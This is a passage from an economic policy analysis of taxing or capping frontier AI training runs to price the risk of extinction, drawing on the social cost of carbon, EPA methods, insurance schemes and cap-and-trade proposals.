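A company facing a heavy American tax could train its models somewhere else or fall behind foreign rivals. Kotchen's formula covers this case too, with a negative *g*. If 30% of the risk that the tax removes at home reappears abroad, *g* is −0.3, and the right tax counting only American deaths falls from $3.4 billion to $2.4 billion. If all of it reappears, the right tax is zero. If development moves to a place with weaker safeguards, more risk could reappear than the tax removed, and the tax would make extinction more likely. The same percentage cut applies to a tax that counts deaths worldwide, so the shift in risk abroad is a reason for a lower tax but not for leaving out foreign deaths.

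Nobody has measured *g* for AI. Large data centers are hard to move, and American companies depend on American staff and customers. A slowdown by the leading companies could also slow the rivals that copy their methods, which would make *g* positive. But a rival government that sees AI as a source of military power might speed up when the United States slows down.

The United States could reduce the problem by taxing every company that sells AI to Americans for the risk its models create, wherever it trains them. A company that wants American customers would then save nothing by moving abroad. The tax would not cover a Chinese company that sells only in China, or a government that builds AI for its own army, so those cases would still require an agreement.

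Congress could also make the rate depend on what other countries do. It could start by counting only American deaths, which would set the rate at $3.4 billion per one-in-a-million chance of extinction, minus an allowance for risk that moves abroad. It could then raise the rate as China and other countries adopt matching taxes. The starting rate would be in Americans' interest even if no other country followed, and the promise of a higher rate would give other governments a reason to join.

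## The social cost of carbon as a model for pricing AI risk

A government that charges $3.4 billion for each one-in-a-million chance of extinction has to work out how much risk each company adds. Climate officials faced a similar problem and developed the social cost of carbon, the present dollar value of all the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. They can value any rule by multiplying that figure by the number of tons the rule prevents. A comparable figure for AI would let officials price a training run the same way.

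### How EPA priced a ton of carbon dioxide

The method in EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) has four steps:

1. Project population, income and emissions up to the year 2300.
2. Run a climate model with those emissions, then again with some extra carbon dioxide, and compare temperatures and sea levels.
3. Convert the difference into dollars of damage in each future year.
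4. Discount each year's damage to the present, add up the years and divide by the number of extra tons.

For a single ton, this comes to

social cost = sum over all years t of (extra damage in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate. EPA builds r from the Ramsey formula and lets it decline over time, because nobody knows what interest rates will be in a century. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different random inputs and takes the average.

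EPA estimates the social cost of carbon with three damage models and averages the results. A ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 costs $120 if the discount rate starts at 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%, all in 2020 dollars. Later tons cost more, reaching $310 in 2050 at the 2% rate, because extra warming does more damage when the world is already hotter and richer people would pay more to avoid it.

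Two of the damage models show where the cost comes from. One is from the Climate Impact Lab, a research group, and the other from Resources for the Future. For a ton emitted in 2030, at the 2% rate:

| Type of damage | Climate Impact Lab | Resources for the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | $179 | $104 |
| Agriculture | $4 | $103 |
| Lost labor productivity | $47 | not included |
| Energy use | −$4 | $10 |
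| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
| Total reported by EPA | $233 | $219 |

Deaths, valued with a VSL, make up 77% of the first total and 47% of the second, so an official price for a global danger already depended heavily on the VSL. The models count only deaths from heat, cold and rising seas, not those from storms, wildfires or infectious disease.

### The figure's status in US policy

US agencies began using the social cost of carbon regularly after a 2008 case about fuel-economy standards. A federal appeals court sent the standards back to the Department of Transportation because the department had given no value to lower emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero".

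Federal agencies have almost stopped using the social cost of carbon. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group that maintained the estimates. A White House memo in May (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*) repeated his charge that the calculation has "a poor basis in empirical science". According to Argus Media, the White House expects agencies to need such an analysis in "few to none" of their decisions. Agencies may still put a dollar value on climate damage where a statute plainly requires it (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*).

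EPA soon applied the policy when it proposed repealing carbon limits on power plants in June 2025. Its analysis gave no dollar value for the added climate damage, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA’s Carbon Pollution Standards* supplied the missing figures and found that the harm to health alone exceeded what power companies would save, and that climate damage widened the gap.

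EPA finalized the repeal in September 2026, according to Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*. The environmental group NRDC has sued to reverse it, as three of its staff report in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* (Hankins, Doniger and Levin, 2026). An AI figure based only on agency guidance could be withdrawn just as easily. Congress could protect it by writing the charge, or a duty to calculate it, into law.

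### The same steps for AI

An AI version of the social cost of carbon needs a unit to replace the ton. A training run is the simplest choice, because companies do few large ones and plan them well ahead. But runs differ enormously in danger, and a company could split one run into several. A quantity of compute is easier to measure. Cloud companies already record its use by the chip-hour, as Christoph notes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum. The risk depends most directly on what a model can do, so the unit could also be an increase in capability, but officials have no agreed scale for measuring that.

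Officials would next compare the chance of catastrophe with and without the unit. Suppose one more training run adds one in a million to the chance of extinction:

- Expected American deaths: 340 million × 0.000001 = 340.
- Value at $10 million per life: 340 × $10 million = $3.4 billion.
- Present value if the danger is ten years away, at a 3% discount rate: $2.5 billion.

If the VSL also grows 2% a year with incomes, the present value is $3.1 billion, so the undiscounted $3.4 billion is a reasonable round figure for a danger at most a decade away. Counting everyone in the world at the same value raises the figure to $82 billion. Smaller catastrophes would need a separate charge of $340 million for each one-in-a-million chance of an event that kills a tenth of Americans.

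To turn the $3.4 billion into a price for compute, suppose the run uses 10^27 operations. The largest runs were approaching that size in January 2026, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026). Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs $30,000, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so the run takes about 700 million chip-hours. The charge is then about $5 per chip-hour, around seven times the chip's own hourly cost if it lasts five years.

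The discount rate matters much less for AI risk than for carbon. Lowering it from 2.5% to 1.5% nearly triples EPA's social cost of carbon, because a ton of carbon dioxide does damage for centuries. If only living people are counted, the same change raises the charge for an AI danger ten years away by only 10%. This weakens an objection in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, which criticizes Acemoglu and Lensman for using the same Ramsey growth framework as climate economists and calls that framework's scientific basis shaky.

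### Testing each step against carbon

A charge on compute would track harm less closely than a charge on carbon does because, as Christoph puts it, "Compute is not harm". A company that burns half as much coal does half as much climate damage, but a company that finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the compute would pay half the charge without making anyone safer. Compute is also used for many things that add no risk of extinction, such as weather forecasting.

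Comparing outcomes with and without the unit is harder still. Climate scientists have physical models of how carbon dioxide warms the planet, and tons from different companies add up, but AI risks may not. Suppose five companies are training equally dangerous models, any one of which would bring the whole one-in-a-million risk. If one company cancels its run, a rival finishes three months later. If safety work lowers the risk by a tenth each year, the delay removes only about 2.6% of it, worth $88 million. Each company could say that its own run makes little difference, so charges based on that difference would cover only a small part of the $3.4 billion. Officials would instead have to divide the total among the companies, and economics alone doesn't determine how.

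Putting a value on the damage is easier for extinction than for climate change, because everyone dies and the number of deaths can be multiplied by the VSL. The probability is the hard part to estimate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't even list the ways AI might cause a disaster, and that nobody can assign a probability to an event they haven't imagined. Climate researchers, by contrast, know which outcomes to look for, such as higher temperatures and rising seas.

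Extinction also happens at most once, so officials can't learn much from experience. Suppose an official thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Ten years of survival would lower the probability of the 1% figure only from 50% to 47.5%. Smaller accidents would be more informative, but only if they have the same causes as extinction would.

### False precision and a price of zero

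The economist Robert Pindyck, coauthor of the disaster models described earlier, thinks that even the carbon models' detailed results give a false impression of knowledge. In a 2013 article, *Climate Change Policy*, he argued that modelers choose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, that nobody knows how strongly temperatures respond to carbon dioxide, and that the formulas linking temperature to lost output have little theory or data behind them. The models also provide almost no information about a possible climate catastrophe, which he considers the main reason to act.

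EPA's newer damage models use much more data, but the criticism still applies. The two totals in the table differ by only 6%, yet agricultural damage is about 25 times larger in one than in the other. When the components differ this much, similar totals are weak evidence that either is right. A model of AI risk with dozens of equations would deserve even more suspicion, because its most important input would be a guess.

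Pindyck's own alternative is simpler. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), he asked experts how likely an extreme loss of output was and how much emissions would have to fall to prevent it. Dividing the expected loss by that reduction gives an average cost per ton. He got $200 or more, but $80–100 after dropping outliers and keeping only the experts who were confident in their answers.

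The same division works for AI. Suppose that 100 large training runs will create all of the extinction risk, in equal shares:

| Total risk of extinction | Added by each run | Charge per run, Americans only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (superforecasters in 2022, by 2050) | 3 in a million | $10 billion |
| 1% (Jones) | 100 in a million | $340 billion |
| 10% | 1,000 in a million | $3.4 trillion |

One in a million is a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe from a large training run, even if the total risk is far below 1%. If the total risk is 1%, the charge is far more than any company has spent on a training run, and it would effectively ban training by any company that couldn't show its model was much safer than average. Basing the charge on average risk is also crude, because if a few runs create most of the danger, they would pay too little and all the others would pay too much.

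The width of this range doesn't justify setting no charge, because zero is also an estimate, and a much more confident one. If each run added only 3 in 10 billion to the chance of extinction, the right charge would be $1 million. An official who sets it at zero is assuming that the added risk is smaller than that, or that benefits to outsiders cancel it out. EPA similarly notes that its carbon figure implicitly values every omitted harm at zero. It cites a study in which including eight climate tipping points raised the cost of a ton by about 25%.

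Pindyck's criticism is therefore a good argument for pricing the risk with a simple calculation whose guesses are explicit. Leaving the risk unpriced would be a poor response to it, and Pindyck himself supports a carbon tax.

### Fat tails and a limit on the loss

An average can also fail if the expected loss is infinite. Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that this can happen with climate change when two conditions hold. The distribution of outcomes must have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse, and utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman argued that people should expect fat tails when they have little data, because they can't rule out extremes beyond anything they have seen.

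Take the utility function −1/C, with today's consumption set at 1. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on:

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Utility lost | Expected loss | Expected loss, capped at death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1% | 9 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| A hundredth | 0.1% | 99 | 0.099 | 0.0045 |
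| A thousandth | 0.01% | 999 | 0.0999 | 0.00045 |

Each further row is ten times less likely but about ten times worse, so it adds another 0.1 to the expected loss. Because the rows go on forever, the total grows without limit. A policy that removed even a small fraction of this risk would be worth any sacrifice, which is the kind of result Nordhaus mocked with his asteroid example.

A VSL makes the answer finite again by limiting how bad an outcome can be. If a life is worth $10 million, death lowers the average American's utility by 4.5 units on this scale. Someone reduced to a thousandth of today's consumption would presumably die, so the loss is 4.5 units rather than 999. Weighted by probability, the capped losses add up to 0.05 units. Multiplying the 1.11% total probability by $10 million gives about $111,000 per American, or $38 trillion for the country.

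Weitzman knew that a limit of this kind would make the result finite. He worried that the result would then depend heavily on the limit, and that nobody knows how to value the loss of civilization. The problem is manageable if only living people count, because official values of a statistical life differ by a factor of about three. But if future people count in full, the limit rises with their number, and there is no limit if humanity could last forever. Using such a limit also means assuming that no outcome is worse than death.

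### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Insurers already estimate losses from events without precedent. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the US Treasury gets them to do this for terrorism. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress created a program in which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury now describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. Responding has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of those required to respond do so.

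In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, had modeled losses of more than $240 billion. The program costs the government only $4–7 million a year. Carpenter and his coauthors want a similar exercise for AI, in which officials write scenarios and insurers price them.

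*Dark Speculation* contains the theory behind the proposal. In its simplest model,

expected yearly loss = (expected number of disasters per year) × (average loss per disaster)

An estimate based only on past events would put the loss from AI catastrophes at zero. Writing scenarios adds disasters that people have imagined but not yet seen. Underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters, and they expect underwriting to lower estimates for implausible scenarios as well as raise them for neglected ones.

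The exercise would be most useful for catastrophes that leave survivors, such as a cyberattack on hospitals and power grids, and less useful for extinction. The Treasury asks insurers how much they would lose if the attack happened, but the VSL already provides that estimate for extinction. The missing number is the probability, which underwriters would have to guess like everyone else. Insurers also count only what their policies cover, mainly property, lost business and workers' compensation, so their totals fall well short of the value of the lives lost. A 1.4% chance of the $240 billion attack would have the same expected damage as a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

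Carpenter and his coauthors concede that an AI disaster could be global and set off others, which would make it much harder to model than a single attack. They reply that terrorism looked uninsurable in late 2001 and now has a working insurance market. That precedent is encouraging for moderate disasters, but the market works partly because the government covers the largest losses. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

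One response is to give AI companies a shared stake in one another's safety. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading companies jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards and review incidents. Another is to sell the risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* recommends catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. The extra return investors demand would give officials a market estimate of the risk.

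Insurance markets can't price extinction. An investor who sold insurance against it would never have to pay, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Competition would therefore push the premium toward zero, however likely extinction was. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure AI disasters and charge developers a mandatory fee based on their risk, but notes that governments couldn't pay after an existential catastrophe either. For extinction, such a fee is a corrective tax, and officials would still have to calculate it from the probability of extinction and the value of a statistical life.

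### Permits instead of a price

A government could also limit the risk directly and let companies trade permits to create it. The European Union began doing this for carbon emissions in 2005. It handed out too many permits at first and their price crashed, but emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47%.

Christoph proposes a similar system for AI. A regulator would cap the total compute used for high-stakes training runs, and companies would need permits for their share. Independent evaluators would assign each developer a risk multiplier. A developer with a multiplier of 0.5, for example, would need half as many permits as one with a multiplier of 1 for a run of the same size. A company could therefore save money by making its model safer.

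The multiplier fixes the main fault of a plain compute charge, but only if evaluators can tell which models are riskier. Although they need only relative risks to set the multiplier, choosing the cap still requires a judgment about total risk and the value of lives. If permits for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction sold for $500 million, companies would spend up to about $1.5 million per expected American life saved to reduce their risk. This is far below the $10 million VSL, so the regulator should tighten the cap until the permit price reaches $3.4 billion.

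Weitzman showed in a 1974 article that a cap can be better than a tax when officials don't know what it costs companies to comply. A tax set at the wrong level leads to the wrong quantity, which is a serious mistake if each extra unit does much more damage than the last. So if danger jumps once training runs pass a certain size, a cap on compute is safer than a tax on it. But if officials could measure risk itself, each extra one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would do the same $3.4 billion of damage, which favors a tax.

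Bornstein and Bedi also propose cap-and-trade for AI computation, but their aims are to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. Their system rewards companies for getting more out of each operation. That makes sense for reducing electricity use, but it could increase the danger if companies use the savings to build more capable models. Bornstein and Bedi also mention deposits that companies would get back if a model caused no safety problems. A deposit would discourage ordinary accidents but not extinction, because losing the money would not matter to a company if no one survived.

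### What AI taxes would measure

Most proposed AI taxes are based on quantities that are easier to measure than risk. Faivre and Cen survey taxes on electricity, revenue, company shares and the text that models produce. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Even AI's electricity use is hard to measure, because the same building may run both AI and ordinary web services. Faivre and Cen point out that taxes have a practical advantage over other regulation because Congress can often pass tax bills with a simple majority.

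Electricity taxes of the size now being discussed would do little to correct for extinction risk. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal to tax data centers 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce emissions. If a chip and its cooling use about one kilowatt, the $3.4 billion charge on a run of 10^27 operations comes to about $5 per kilowatt-hour, nearly a hundred times as much. A tax at that rate would also fall just as heavily on data centers used for other purposes, such as storing hospital records.

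A small tax could still fund better measurement of the risk. It would only have to raise enough to pay the evaluators, so its rate wouldn't depend on the value of a life. If the evaluators learned to tell safer models from more dangerous ones, Congress could then replace the tax with a charge on the risk itself.
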